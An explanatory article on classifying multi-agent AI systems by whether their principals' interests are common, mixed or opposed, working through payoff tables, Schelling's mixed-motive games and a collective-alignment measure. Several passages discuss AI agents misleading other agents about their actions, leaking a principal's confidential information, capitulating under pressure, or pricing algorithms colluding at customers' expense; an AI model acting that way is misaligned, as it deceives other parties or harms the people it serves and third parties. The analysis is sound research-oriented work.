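# Classifying multi-agent AI by whether the principals' interests agree

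## Agents, principals and payoffs

A multi-agent AI system consists of two or more AI agents whose actions affect one another's results. One way to classify such systems is by whether the people and organisations the agents work for want the same outcome, partly different outcomes or opposite ones. Researchers in cooperative AI, which studies how people and machines can improve their joint welfare, use this classification. They take most of their concepts from game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each party's result depends on what the others do.

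### Three settings

A software firm uses a team of coding agents, in which an orchestrator splits up a task and assigns the pieces to the others. *MS-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for this kind of delegation, includes a configuration with three sub-agents. One plans, one explores the existing files, and one edits the code. The first two don't have permission to change anything. The firm is the principal, meaning the party the agents act for. It wants working software, and none of the agents works for anyone else.

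Suppose two strangers ask their AI assistants to book a hotel in the same small town for the same weekend. Each traveller is a principal who wants a good room at a good price and has nothing against the other. If two hundred rooms are free, both can have what they want, but if only one is left, one traveller's gain is the other's loss. Commercial assistants already do part of this job. Rijo (2026), in *Google AI Mode completes hotel bookings with 10 partners in US rollout*, reported the launch of such a service in August, though the traveller still picks the room type and completes the purchase, according to Google's *3 new ways to plan and book travel in Search*. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) studied a simplified version of the travellers' problem. Its agents repeatedly decided whether to try for a shared resource, without knowing the resource's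 capacity or how many other agents there were. Greater sophistication helped or harmed the population depending on the ratio of capacity to agents.

The principals' interests conflict more sharply in poker. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (2026) announced a tournament in which leading AI models play heads-up (two-player) no-limit Texas hold'em. If each model played with a different owner's money, the two owners would be the principals, and each would win only what the other lost.

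### What counts as an agent, and who counts as a principal

In *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) define an agent built on a language model as a system that works in a loop: it plans how to make progress on a task, acts with the tools it has, observes the outcome and repeats. A single prompt and its reply contain no such loop. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) instead requires a system to generate its own policy for reaching a goal. This excludes a Kubernetes operator, a program that manages software on a cluster of servers by fixed rules, but Reid and colleagues count rule-based automation as another form of AI agent. The disagreement does not affect the three settings, because their agents all choose their own steps toward a goal.

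*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* leaves authority out of its definition of an agent because authority belongs to the relationship between an agent and its principal. Qian, Fang and Li (2026) define that relationship in *MPAC*, which presents a protocol (a set of rules for exchanging messages) for agents that answer to different people. In their definition, a principal is the entity an agent acts for and is accountable to. It can be a user, a team, an organisation or an automated system with delegated authority. A system is single-principal if all its agents answer to the same principal, directly or through an orchestrator. It is multi-principal if at least two independent principals each have an agent and none has authority over the others' agents.

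The mention of automated systems matters for the coding team because its orchestrator instructs subagents. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company's Claude models should behave, makes an orchestrating Claude a principal for its Claude subagents. Whatever the subagents send back counts as information, not instructions. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) also calls the delegating agent the principal. The coding team therefore has two principals in a sense, the firm and the orchestrator, but they are not independent. The orchestrator has only the authority the firm gave it, so the team remains a single-principal system.

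It is less obvious how far up the chain of command to go when counting principals. In the MPAC paper's opening example, two engineers on one software team each run a coding agent. One agent starts patching a bug in the login code while the other reorganises the same files. Qian and colleagues treat this as a multi-principal case because neither engineer has authority over the other's agent. One could object that both engineers have the same employer, who could settle the conflict. The answer depends on who can give orders to both agents during the work, and any description of a system has to choose one level of authority and use it consistently.

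A single principal can settle any dispute among its agents. Independent principals have to reach an agreement, follow a policy they accepted beforehand, or take the dispute to an arbiter they all recognise.

Some papers use "principal" for situations that this definition leaves out. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) considers one agent that serves several users, each with their own utility function (a rule that assigns each outcome a number for how much that user values it). The users' interests may well clash, but they share one agent instead of having one each. *AuthorityLens* (2026) uses the term as in computer security, where a principal is any holder of authority, including an AI agent. Adding another agent to the firm's coding team can therefore add a principal in this sense, although the firm is still the only independent principal under the definition of Qian and colleagues.

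### Reading a payoff table

Judging whether two principals' interests agree requires a description of what each of them wants. Game theorists start with each principal's preferences, which rank the possible outcomes from best to worst. They then express these preferences as payoffs, which are numbers that are higher for outcomes the principal likes better. A payoff need not be money. A traveller's payoff might combine the price of the room, its location and the bother of changing plans.

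Suppose the hotel lets the two travellers, Maria and Tom, hold rooms for an hour before paying. Each assistant can hold one room, or hold several and pick the best later. The payoffs below come from a game called Chicken, as *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) presents it. In the original story, two drivers head toward each other, and each can swerve or go straight.

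| | Tom's assistant holds one room | Tom's assistant holds several |
|---|---|---|
| **Maria's assistant holds one room** | Maria 1, Tom 1 | Maria 0.5, Tom 1.5 |
| **Maria's assistant holds several** | Maria 1.5, Tom 0.5 | Maria 0, Tom 0 |

In the top left cell, both assistants show restraint and both travellers get a decent room. In the top right, Tom's assistant holds several rooms and finds him the best one, while Maria takes what is left. The bottom left is the same with Tom and Maria swapped. In the bottom right, the two assistants' holds cover every room, so the hotel's system cancels all the holds and neither traveller gets a room.

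A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each party, from which no party gains by changing only its own strategy. We can find one by checking, for each cell, whether either traveller would do better if only their own assistant acted differently. The top left cell fails this check because Maria's payoff would rise from 1 to 1.5 if her assistant switched to holding several rooms. The bottom right fails too, because her payoff would rise from 0 to 0.5 if her assistant switched to one room. In the top right cell, a switch by Maria's assistant would lower her payoff from 0.5 to 0, and a switch by Tom's would lower his from 1.5 to 1. That cell is therefore an equilibrium, and the bottom left is too, by the same reasoning. Maria prefers the bottom left equilibrium, and Tom prefers the top right.

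The Pareto frontier contains the outcomes in which no party can do better without another doing worse. Three of the four cells lie on it. Moving from the top left to the top right, for instance, helps Tom but hurts Maria. The bottom right lies off the frontier because both travellers would prefer any of the other three cells. An outcome can be on the frontier without being an equilibrium, as with the top left cell.

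The reverse can also happen. If each assistant chooses by tossing a fair coin, holding one room and holding several both give an average payoff of 0.75, so neither traveller can gain by changing only their own assistant's strategy, and the coin tosses are also an equilibrium. But they put the assistants in the bottom right cell a quarter of the time, and the average of 0.75 is worse for both travellers than the 1 that each would get if both assistants held a single room. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, perhaps the best-known game of this kind, the equilibrium involves no randomness. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium of a single round is for both to defect, although both would be better off if both cooperated.

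The two equilibria in which neither traveller randomises depend only on how each traveller ranks the outcomes, so raising the payoffs of 1.5 to 100 would not change them. It would change the probabilities in the random equilibrium, which depend on how much better one outcome is than another.

### Four questions about the same system

A classification axis is a single question whose answers sort systems into groups. Reid and colleagues, for example, ask how much common governance binds the agents. At one end a single organisation governs all of them, in the middle several organisations agree on rules for a shared environment, and at the other end there is no central authority. Two axes are distinct when the answer on one does not determine the answer on the other.

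Discussions of multi-agent AI easily run together four such questions:

- How many independent principals are there?
- Do the principals' interests agree?
- Does each agent serve its own principal?
- How do the agents connect with one another?

The coding team shows that the number of principals and the connections between agents are separate questions. The firm's agents work under an orchestrator, but a single principal's agents can also work without one. Carlini, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, set 16 agents to work on a shared codebase with no orchestrating agent. Each agent chose its own next task and wrote a small text file to claim it. Like the firm, this team had one principal, but its agents were arranged quite differently. The connections also don't determine what the principals want. If the hotel made both travellers' assistants take instructions from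 one central booking agent, Maria and Tom would still both want the best room.

Whether an agent serves its principal depends on how the agent behaves. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) lists several ways an agent can fail its principal when dealing with another party. It may leak what the principal told it in confidence. It may also capitulate, giving up the principal's stated position under an ultimatum, false urgency or mere repetition. An agent that refuses every request leaks nothing but also fails its principal. If Maria's assistant reveals the highest price she would pay, it serves her badly, but it does not change her interests or Tom's.

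Dafoe and colleagues describe coordination between a person and that person's AI agent as a "vertical" problem, in which the person's wishes take priority, and coordination between two or more principals as a "horizontal" problem, in which everyone's preferences count. Solving the vertical problem does not solve the horizontal one. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, point out that aligning each agent with its own principal is not enough to prevent conflict if the principals' interests diverge. For example, two poker agents that are perfectly loyal to their principals would still try to win each other's chips.

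Whether the principals' interests agree deserves its own axis because it determines whether an agent that serves its principal well has any reason to mislead or exploit another agent. Hammond and colleagues note that when all the agents have the same preferences and can communicate, one of them can announce what it will do and the rest can follow. The announcing agent has no incentive to lie, and the others have none to deviate. For example, a coding agent that pursues the firm's goal gains nothing by telling the orchestrator that a broken function works.

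In the travellers' case, by contrast, Maria's assistant has a reason to say it has placed several holds before it has placed any. If Tom's assistant believes this, its best reply is to hold just one room, which gives Maria 1.5. But Tom's assistant has a reason to disbelieve it, and if it does, both travellers may end up with nothing. In poker, the players can tell each other almost nothing useful, because any message that one would want the other to hear is one the other does better to ignore.

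An agent that has a reason to mislead may still not do so, because developers also train their models to behave in certain ways whatever the incentives. Anthropic asks Claude to be honest and considerate toward the other side in a negotiation, without representing that side's interests. An assistant that followed this instruction would not invent the holds, even though Maria might get a better room if it did.

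## Common, mixed and opposed interests

In game theory, a game is any situation that a payoff table can describe. Dafoe and colleagues sort games by how the players' payoffs move together. In a game of pure common interest, whatever raises one player's payoff also raises the others'. In a game of pure conflicting interest, whatever raises one player's payoff lowers the others'. In a mixed-motive game, the players' interests agree over some outcomes and clash over others. These definitions refer to agents' payoffs, but they apply equally to principals. *Mixed Motive Settings*, a unit of an introductory course from the Cooperative AI Foundation, calls the three classes "fully cooperative", "fully competitive" and "mixed-motive".

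### From zero-sum games to mixed motives

Game theorists began with opposed interests. The mathematician John von Neumann published the first part of the theory in 1928 and developed it with the economist Oskar Morgenstern. Most of their book, *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), deals with zero-sum games, in which the players' payoffs add up to zero in every outcome. (In a constant-sum game, they add up to some other fixed number.) General games whose sum can vary appear only in the eleventh of its twelve chapters. Adding up different people's payoffs requires a common unit, so von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed that everyone wants money, that money passes freely from person to person, and that it is identical with whatever satisfaction each person seeks.

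Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, was more interested in strikes, blackmail and the threat of nuclear war, where the two sides are at odds but both want to avoid disaster. He objected that dividing games into zero-sum and non-zero-sum left games of purely common interest without a name. He instead plotted each outcome as a point, with one player's payoff on the horizontal axis and the other's on the vertical. The points all lie on a downward-sloping line if the players' interests are purely opposed, and on an upward-sloping line if they are purely common. In the games between, at least one pair of points slopes up and at least one pair slopes down. Schelling called these "mixed-motive" games, and explained that "mixed" refers to each player's relation to the other, who is part partner and part rival, and not to any uncertainty about what a player wants.

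The idea was less obvious than it now looks. In the preface to the 1980 edition of *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling recalled a visit from John Strachey, a Marxist economist who had become Britain's defence minister. Strachey had always known that conflict and common interest could coexist, but he had thought of them as separable until he read the book.

Schelling also showed that the same two people with the same choices can fall into any of the three classes. Sherlock Holmes and Moriarty are on separate trains, out of contact, and each must decide whether to get off at the next station. If Moriarty wins a prize when they get off at the same station and Holmes wins it when they don't, their interests are opposed. If both win a prize for getting off at the same station, their interests are common. If both win by meeting, but Holmes wins more at one station and Moriarty more at another,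 their interests are mixed.

### Four payoff tables

Suppose Maria's and Tom's self-driving cars approach each other on an unmarked road. It doesn't matter which side they keep to, as long as both keep left or both keep right.

| | Tom's car keeps left | Tom's car keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **Maria's car keeps left** | Maria 1, Tom 1 | Maria 0, Tom 0 |
| **Maria's car keeps right** | Maria 0, Tom 0 | Maria 1, Tom 1 |

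Maria and Tom rank the four cells in the same way, so this is a game of common interest. It has two equilibria without randomness, one where both players choose left and one where both choose right.

*Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) gives an example of mixed motives in which two charitable funds, each managed by an AI, have $10,000 each to give away. Both funds value climate donations at 2 units per dollar, whoever makes them. Fund 1 values cleaning the streets of Town 1 at 3 units per dollar, and Fund 2 values cleaning the streets of Town 2 at the same rate. If both give to the climate, each fund gets 40,000 units, which is 2 units for each of the 20,000 dollars donated. If Fund 1 cleans its streets while Fund 2 gives to the climate, Fund 1 gets 30,000 units from the streets and 20,000 from Fund 2's donation, for a total of 50,000. The table below gives all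 the payoffs in tens of thousands of units.

| | Fund 2 gives to the climate | Fund 2 gives locally |
|---|---|---|
| **Fund 1 gives to the climate** | Fund 1: 4, Fund 2: 4 | Fund 1: 2, Fund 2: 5 |
| **Fund 1 gives locally** | Fund 1: 5, Fund 2: 2 | Fund 1: 3, Fund 2: 3 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which giving locally counts as defecting, so both funds end up with 3 when they could have had 4. The funds agree that the top left cell is better than the bottom right, but they rank the other two cells in opposite order.

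The Stag Hunt also has mixed motives. Two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, while each can catch hares alone. The payoffs come from Clifton's (2020) *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda on how advanced AI systems might fail to cooperate.

| | Tom hunts the stag | Tom hunts hares |
|---|---|---|
| **Maria hunts the stag** | Maria 3, Tom 3 | Maria 0, Tom 2 |
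| **Maria hunts hares** | Maria 2, Tom 0 | Maria 1, Tom 1 |

In the Stag Hunt, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium because neither hunter would leave the stag for hares if the other stayed. Both hunting hares is also an equilibrium. Clifton compares such games by "greed", which is what a player gains by defecting when the other cooperates, and "fear", which is what a player saves by defecting when the other defects. In the funds' game, both are 1. In the Stag Hunt, fear is also 1 but greed is minus 1, so a hunter's only reason to abandon the stag is the worry that the other will.

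The usual example of opposed interests is matching pennies. Maria and Tom each lay down a coin, and Maria wins if the two sides match.

| | Tom shows heads | Tom shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Maria shows heads** | Maria 1, Tom 0 | Maria 0, Tom 1 |
| **Maria shows tails** | Maria 0, Tom 1 | Maria 1, Tom 0 |

In every cell, one player gets the better result and the other gets the worse one. The payoffs always add up to 1, so the game is constant-sum.

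### Wanting the same prize

A game is symmetric if it looks the same from both players' positions. The driving game, the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt are all symmetric, and so is rock-paper-scissors, in which the players' interests are opposed. A game's class therefore can't be inferred from its symmetry.

Many AI agents will have identical instructions, but their principals' interests may still be opposed. For example, two assistants might both be told to get the last hotel room for their client. Maria's assistant succeeds if Maria gets the room, and Tom's succeeds if Tom gets it. One can reveal the conflict by describing the outcomes without "my" or "your" and asking each principal to rank them. Maria ranks "Maria gets the room" first, and Tom ranks it last.

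Parties can have a common interest without receiving equal payoffs. Schelling requires only that they rank all the outcomes identically. If one business partner takes 90 percent of the profit and the other takes 10, both still prefer more profit to less. The Cooperative AI Foundation's definition of a fully cooperative setting is stricter, because what is good for one agent must be "equally good" for another.

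### Changing the units

The unit and zero point of a payoff are arbitrary, like those of a temperature scale. We can multiply all of Maria's payoffs by the same positive number, or add the same amount to each, without changing her choices, even between gambles. The essay *"Zero Sum" is a misnomer* applies this to matching pennies. If one player's payoffs are multiplied by 100 and the other's left alone, the payoffs add up to 100 in two cells and to 1 in the other two. The game is no longer constant-sum, but neither player's preferences have changed. If we classified games by the sum of their payoffs, a change of units could therefore move a game from one class to another.

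The downward slope remains when the payoffs are measured in different units. A two-player game is strictly competitive if, whenever both players change their strategies, either both average payoffs stay the same or one rises and the other falls. This must also hold for random strategies. In *A Note on Strictly Competitive Games*, Adler, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou (2009) proved that every game that passes this test is a zero-sum game in different units.

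One of their two proofs starts by writing the second player's payoffs as losses and rescaling both sets of numbers to run from 0 to 1. The first player's best cell must be the second player's worst, and vice versa, so the two sets match wherever either number is 0 or 1. If they differed elsewhere, some cell would have the widest gap. The players could then choose random strategies that the first player values exactly as much as that cell, and that sometimes lead to a cell with no gap. Because the game is strictly competitive, the second player would also value the two equally, so the average gap under the random strategies would equal the widest gap. That is impossible, because an average that includes a cell with no gap must be smaller than the widest gap. The two sets must therefore match everywhere. *Two-Person Adversarial Games are Zero-Sum* (2024) extends the result to a more general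 setting.

When players can use random strategies, ranking the outcomes in opposite orders isn't enough to make their interests fully opposed. For example, if three outcomes have payoffs of 4 and 0, 3 and 3, and 0 and 4, the players rank them in opposite orders. But a coin toss between the first and last gives each player an average of 2, so both prefer the middle outcome, which gives each of them 3. Their motives are therefore mixed once gambles count as outcomes. Schelling noted a similar difficulty with common interest. Two players who rank three outcomes the same way may still disagree about whether the middle one is better than a coin toss between the other two.

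For the same reason, a contest over a fixed amount of money need not be a zero-sum game. If two poker players both dislike risk, they may both prefer splitting a pot to tossing a coin for it. Their winnings add up to the same amount either way, but their interests partly agree.

### What the class changes for the agents

In matching pennies, Maria can choose between heads and tails by flipping a fair coin. She will then win half the time on average, whatever Tom does, even if he knows her method. Equilibrium strategies give a similar guarantee in every two-player zero-sum game. Dafoe and colleagues point out that, even when such a game has several equilibria, any equilibrium strategy for one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy for the other, and a computer can find an equilibrium strategy efficiently. An agent can therefore prepare without any information about its opponent.

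Much of this convenience disappears with a third player. *Zero-sum Polymatrix Games*, by Cai, Candogan and colleagues, studies networks of two-player games in which all players' payoffs add up to zero. A computer can still find an equilibrium efficiently in these games. But different equilibria can give the same player different payoffs, combining players' strategies from different equilibria may not produce another equilibrium, and an equilibrium strategy may not be the one that best protects a player against the worst case.

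Players with a common interest have no opponent, but they still need to choose compatible actions. In the driving game, both cars can keep left or both can keep right, but they crash if one keeps left and the other keeps right. The coin toss that protected Maria in matching pennies would cause a crash half the time. The players need a reason to expect the same solution, and Schelling found that people are quite good at finding one. When he asked people to pick any positive number, they usually chose one like 3, 7, 13, 100 or 1. When he asked them to pick the number that others would pick, and everyone knew that everyone was trying to match, most chose 1, which stands out as the first positive whole number. Nothing in the payoffs favours 1, so the players succeed by using information that the payoff table leaves out. The claim files of Carlini's coding agents similarly helped them coordinate,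 since two agents doing the same task waste effort.

With mixed motives, agents also need to consider whether they can trust each other. Hunting the stag is an equilibrium strategy, but a hunter who tries it gets nothing if the other goes after hares. Talking is of limited help because hunters have a reason to say they will hunt the stag whether or not they mean it. In Clifton's table, a hunter who plans to catch hares gets 2 if the other goes for the stag and only 1 otherwise.

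In the Prisoner's Dilemma, even sincere promises are not enough to secure cooperation. Suppose both charitable funds announce that they will give to the climate, and both believe the announcements. Each would still get 5 instead of 4 by breaking its word if the other keeps its own. The funds therefore need some way to commit themselves.

These problems can be serious even when the parties agree about almost everything. Conitzer and Oesterheld consider two agents that each provide half of a service and choose the quality of their own half, from 0 to 7. The service is only as good as the worse half. Each agent's payoff is the quality of the service, plus a bonus of 4 if its own half is the worse one, or 2 if the halves are equal. If both choose 7, each gets 9. But an agent that drops to 6 gets 10, so the other has reason to drop to 5, and so on. The only equilibrium is for both to choose 0,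 which gives each agent 2. Widening the range of qualities while keeping the bonuses fixed would bring the agents' interests arbitrarily close to agreement, but both would still choose 0 in equilibrium.

Games in which the players' interests are almost completely opposed can be easier to handle than those with more mixed interests. *Monotone Near-Zero-Sum Games* (2025) defines a class of games that are close to zero-sum and presents an algorithm that solves them as a sequence of zero-sum problems. The result concerns how quickly an algorithm finds an equilibrium, and players who could both gain still need to trust each other.

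### How rare is pure opposition?

Schelling thought that even war is pure conflict only when it is a war of complete extermination. Dafoe and colleagues support a similar view by counting games. They use a taxonomy, popularised by Robinson and Goforth, of the 144 games in which two players each have two actions and rank the four outcomes without ties. The players have some common interest in the great majority of these games.

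When two players have two actions each, six of the 144 distinct games are purely opposed. Each player can rank the four outcomes in 24 ways, so the two players' rankings can combine in 24 times 24, or 576, ways. Swapping the rows or the columns of a table only relabels the actions, so each game appears four times among the 576, leaving 144 distinct games. For each ranking by the first player, exactly one of the second player's 24 rankings is its reverse, so 24 of the 576 combinations are purely opposed, which makes six distinct games. With three actions each, there are nine outcomes and 362,880 possible rankings, only one of which is the reverse of the first player's.

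The argument from three or more parties is stronger, because it does not depend on counting. Suppose Maria's gain always means a loss for both Tom and a third traveller, Priya. Then Tom and Priya lose together, so their interests cannot also be opposed to each other. Dafoe and colleagues add that a third player usually gives at least two players a chance to cooperate, if only against the third. For the same reason, no setting with three agents that all care about the outcome can meet the Cooperative AI Foundation's definition of fully competitive, which requires that what is good for one agent is always bad for all the others.

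The players in a three-player zero-sum game need not all be opposed to one another. *“Zero Sum” is a misnomer* points out that any two-player game can be embedded in one. Suppose we add to the funds' Prisoner's Dilemma a third player who makes no choices and loses whatever the two funds gain. The payoffs then sum to zero, but the funds face the same dilemma as before.

None of this shows how often opposed interests arise in life. The count of 144 gives each possible game the same weight, no matter how often people meet it. It also leaves out games with ties, such as matching pennies and the driving game. More importantly, it makes common interest look as rare as opposition, because only one of the second player's 24 rankings is identical to the first player's, which again gives six games out of 144. Yet drivers share an interest in passing one another safely, and they do so all day. Dafoe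 and colleagues also say that pure opposition is relatively rare in the real world, but they present this as a belief.

Columbus, Molho and colleagues (2020), in *Interdependence and Cooperation in Daily Life*, asked people to report on their social situations over a week. In one study, 139 romantic couples described 6,766 situations with their partners. In another, 284 people described 7,248 situations with any other person. In both, people mostly saw their interests as corresponding, and partners who reported on the same situation largely agreed about it. Van Lange and Columbus (2021), drawing on similar Dutch data, also describe encounters with strangers as fairly benign on average.

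These studies make it plausible that pure opposition is uncommon among people, but they measured perceptions, and the encounters people delegate to AI agents may not be typical. Someone may hand a negotiation to an agent because it is difficult. The studies also graded conflict on a scale, whereas under the strict definition a single disagreement about which of two outcomes is better is enough to make a situation mixed. Many of the situations that people saw as harmonious would therefore probably count as mixed. This fits the Cooperative AI Foundation's remark that virtually all human interactions could be described as mixed-motive, but it also means that the mixed class covers very different degrees of conflict.

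Researchers who build learning systems have studied opposed interests a good deal. Dafoe and colleagues examined which multi-agent papers researchers in different fields cited. Work on conflicting interests received about 10 to 15 percent of these citations in machine learning and reinforcement learning, 2 percent in economics and 4 percent in other multi-agent research. They suggest that the difference may exist because two-player zero-sum games are mathematically convenient.

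### Redrawing the setting

Whether interests are common, mixed or opposed depends on which parties, actions and outcomes are considered. Schelling describes an experiment by Moore and Berkowitz in which two teams of three people played against each other. Teammates sat apart and could talk only by telephone, and all six telephones were on the same line, so everyone heard everything. Interests were opposed between the two teams but common among teammates, who had to coordinate without helping the other side.

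Whether interests are opposed depends just as much on the available actions. Suppose a hotel has one room left, worth $200 to Maria and $50 to Tom after paying the price. If one of them must get the room and the other nothing, their interests are opposed. Now suppose their assistants can send money through a service that charges $10. Maria's assistant could pay $90 for Tom's assistant to drop out, and Tom would receive $80 of it. Maria would gain $110 and Tom $80. Both prefer this to Tom getting the room, which would give Maria nothing and Tom $50. The possibility of a payment has turned opposed interests into mixed motives, even with the $10 fee.

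Repetition can have the same effect. Suppose there is one room on each of two weekends. Maria values it at 3 on the first weekend and 1 on the second, while Tom values it at 1 and then 3. On either weekend alone, one traveller's gain is the other's loss. Over both weekends, they can trade so that each gets the room on the weekend they value more. Each then gets 3, compared with 1 if they swapped weekends. If each valued the two weekends equally, they would have nothing to trade and their interests would stay opposed. Schelling's general rule is that two purely opposed games played together leave room for negotiation unless their payoff lines have the same slope.

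A repeated Prisoner's Dilemma stays in the mixed class, but its equilibria change. Suppose the two funds face the same choice every year with no known end. Each gives to the climate until the other fails to, then gives locally for ever. A fund that breaks the pattern gets 5 this year and 3 in every later year, instead of 4 every year. It gains 1 now and loses 1 a year from then on, so it does no better overall as long as each year counts at least half as much as the one before. But there are many other equilibria, and *Most Prisoner’s Dilemmas are Stag Hunts; Most Stag Hunts are Schelling Problems* notes that some favour one player and some the other. If the players insist on different ones, they may end up defecting for good.

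A binding contract can go further. Conitzer and Oesterheld suggest that each fund could make its climate donation conditional on the other's. If both are bound by such an agreement, neither can give to the climate unless the other does. Only two outcomes remain, one worth 4 to each fund and the other worth 3. Both funds rank these outcomes the same way, so their interests are now common.

A weaker contract might fine a fund only if it gives locally while the other gives to the climate. A fine of 2 would lower that fund's payoff from 5 to 3. Each fund would then do best by matching the other's choice, and the game would be a Stag Hunt. Bruns (2018) maps how changes to the ranking of outcomes can turn a Prisoner's Dilemma first into a Stag Hunt and then into a game without conflict.

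The funds have a common interest only while the terms of the contract are fixed. Suppose Fund 1 proposes to give $8,000 to the climate and spend $2,000 on its own streets, while Fund 2 gives its full $10,000 to the climate. Fund 1 would get 42,000 units and Fund 2 36,000. Both would still do better than the 30,000 they each get without a contract, but Fund 2 would prefer the equal terms, which give each fund 40,000. If the setting includes negotiating the terms, the funds have mixed motives again.

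Finally, the class can depend on whether the list of parties includes everyone the outcome harms. Suppose Maria and Tom are sharing a hotel room and both want the quietest one. The hotel can give it to them only by moving Priya, who has already booked it, to a room above the bar. Maria and Tom have a common interest, but if Priya is on the list, the motives are mixed. Similarly, Conitzer and Oesterheld note that we generally want firms to compete on price, so cooperation between their pricing algorithms can be a problem. A payoff table that listed only the firms would show what they gain by cooperating but not what their customers lose.

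## Measuring how far interests agree

The mixed class covers very different degrees of conflict, so several researchers have tried to replace the three classes with a scale from pure opposition to common interest. Their measures use the sizes of the payoffs as well as their order, because players can rank the outcomes the same way whether they disagree over one dollar or a million.

### Collective alignment

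Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, define a measure called collective alignment. It is 1 if all the players have identical preferences, including preferences between gambles, and 0 if the game is constant-sum. In their main example, two self-driving cars each choose between the autobahn, which gives a payoff of 6, and a beachfront road, which gives 2. If both cars choose the same road, congestion lowers each car's payoff by 3 on the autobahn or by 2 on the beachfront road.

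| | Tom's car takes A | Tom's car takes B |
|---|---|---|
| **Maria's car takes A** | Maria's car 3, Tom's car 3 | Maria's car 6, Tom's car 2 |
| **Maria's car takes B** | Maria's car 2, Tom's car 6 | Maria's car 0, Tom's car 0 |

These payoffs describe what the cars aim for. Their passengers may want something else, but the same calculation works for either.

The calculation first centres each car's payoffs by subtracting their average. Maria's car averages 2.75 over the four cells, so its payoff of 6 becomes 3.25 and its payoff of 0 becomes −2.75. The next step scales the centred payoffs by dividing them by their overall size. With the Euclidean norm, this size is the square root of the sum of their squares, which is 4.33 for each car. Centring and scaling remove the arbitrary zero point and unit, so two players with the same preferences end up with the same list of numbers.

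To find the group's list, we add the players' centred payoffs in each cell and divide each total by the sum of the sizes of the players' centred payoffs, which is 8.66 here. The two cars' payoffs are equal in size, so the result is the average of their scaled lists.

| | Both take A | Maria's A, Tom's B | Maria's B, Tom's A | Both take B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Maria's car, centred** | 0.25 | 3.25 | −0.75 | −2.75 |
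| **Maria's car, scaled** | 0.06 | 0.75 | −0.17 | −0.64 |
| **Tom's car, scaled** | 0.06 | −0.17 | 0.75 | −0.64 |
| **Group** | 0.06 | 0.29 | 0.29 | −0.64 |

Finally, we measure how far each player is from the group. Maria's car differs from it by 0.46 in each of the two middle columns and by nothing in the others. The square root of 0.46² + 0.46² is 0.65, and Tom's car is equally far away. Collective alignment is 1 minus the average distance, or about 0.35. In general:

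collective alignment = 1 − Σ (mᵢ / M) × ‖g − vᵢ‖

Here vᵢ is player i's scaled list, mᵢ is the size of that player's payoffs before scaling, M is the sum of the mᵢ, and g is the group's list. The bars stand for the size of the difference between two lists. Players with larger payoffs count for more in the average.

The formula is simpler for two players whose payoffs are equal in size. The group's list then lies halfway between the players' lists, so each player's distance from the group is half the distance between the players. That distance depends only on the correlation between their payoffs, which runs from −1 to 1, and collective alignment is 1 − √((1 − correlation)/2). The two cars' payoffs have a correlation of about 0.15, which gives a score of 0.35. Uncorrelated payoffs would give 0.29, so the cars' score indicates only slightly more agreement than that.

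### What the score can predict

In one Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. The correlation between their payoffs is −0.69, so collective alignment is about 0.08, close to the score for a constant-sum game. Yet both players would triple their payoffs by moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation. The score is low because the formula weights all four cells equally. In two of them, the players' payoffs differ by 5, which outweighs the 2 that each would gain from mutual cooperation.

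The result also depends on how one centres and scales the payoffs. Sourbut and colleagues keep the numbers simple in an appendix by centring the payoffs on the middle of their range and measuring size by the largest entry. The cars then score 1/3, much as before, but the Prisoner's Dilemma scores exactly 0. They note that measuring size this way can make preferences look completely misaligned when they are not opposite, and their general definition rules it out.

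A high score can be just as misleading. According to Lemma 4 of the same paper, collective alignment can approach 1 while the welfare loss in a game's only equilibrium approaches its maximum, even if every agent shares its principal's preferences and always chooses its best reply. The proof uses the Traveller's Dilemma, in which two people each name a number, both receive roughly the lower one, and the person who named it gets a small bonus.

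Conitzer and Oesterheld's two-part service, in which the agent with the worse half gets a bonus of 4, has the same structure. The table below shows the effect of widening the range of qualities while keeping the bonuses the same. The welfare loss is the gap between the best available average payoff and the average payoff in equilibrium. Dividing it by the gap between the average if all players got their highest payoffs and the average if all got their lowest makes the games comparable.

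| Range of qualities | Collective alignment | Welfare loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 7 | 0.29 | 0.70 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| 0 to 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.997 |

When qualities run up to 1,000, a bonus of 4 hardly affects the correlation, which depends mostly on the large differences between outcomes. But the equilibrium depends on small comparisons. An agent deciding whether to go one step below the other compares the bonus with the one unit of quality it would lose, and the bonus is still worth more.

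Collective alignment limits the gap between the average payoff if each player could have its favourite outcome and the best average that is possible. In the two-car game, these averages are 6 and 4. But each car does better on A whatever the other does, so both take A and get 3. Collective alignment does not limit this further loss, from 4 to 3.

Games with the same scores can also pose different problems. The Stag Hunt and the hotel game, in which Maria's and Tom's assistants decide how many rooms to hold, both have a correlation of 0.2 and a collective alignment of 0.37. But the hunters mainly need to trust each other, while Maria and Tom prefer different equilibria. The scores alone don't show whether the players need reassurance or a way to take turns.

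Outcomes that nobody would choose can also change the score. Suppose we give each player in matching pennies a button that makes both players lose 100. Neither player can gain by pressing it, but collective alignment still rises from 0 to 0.99 because both players agree that the five new outcomes are terrible.

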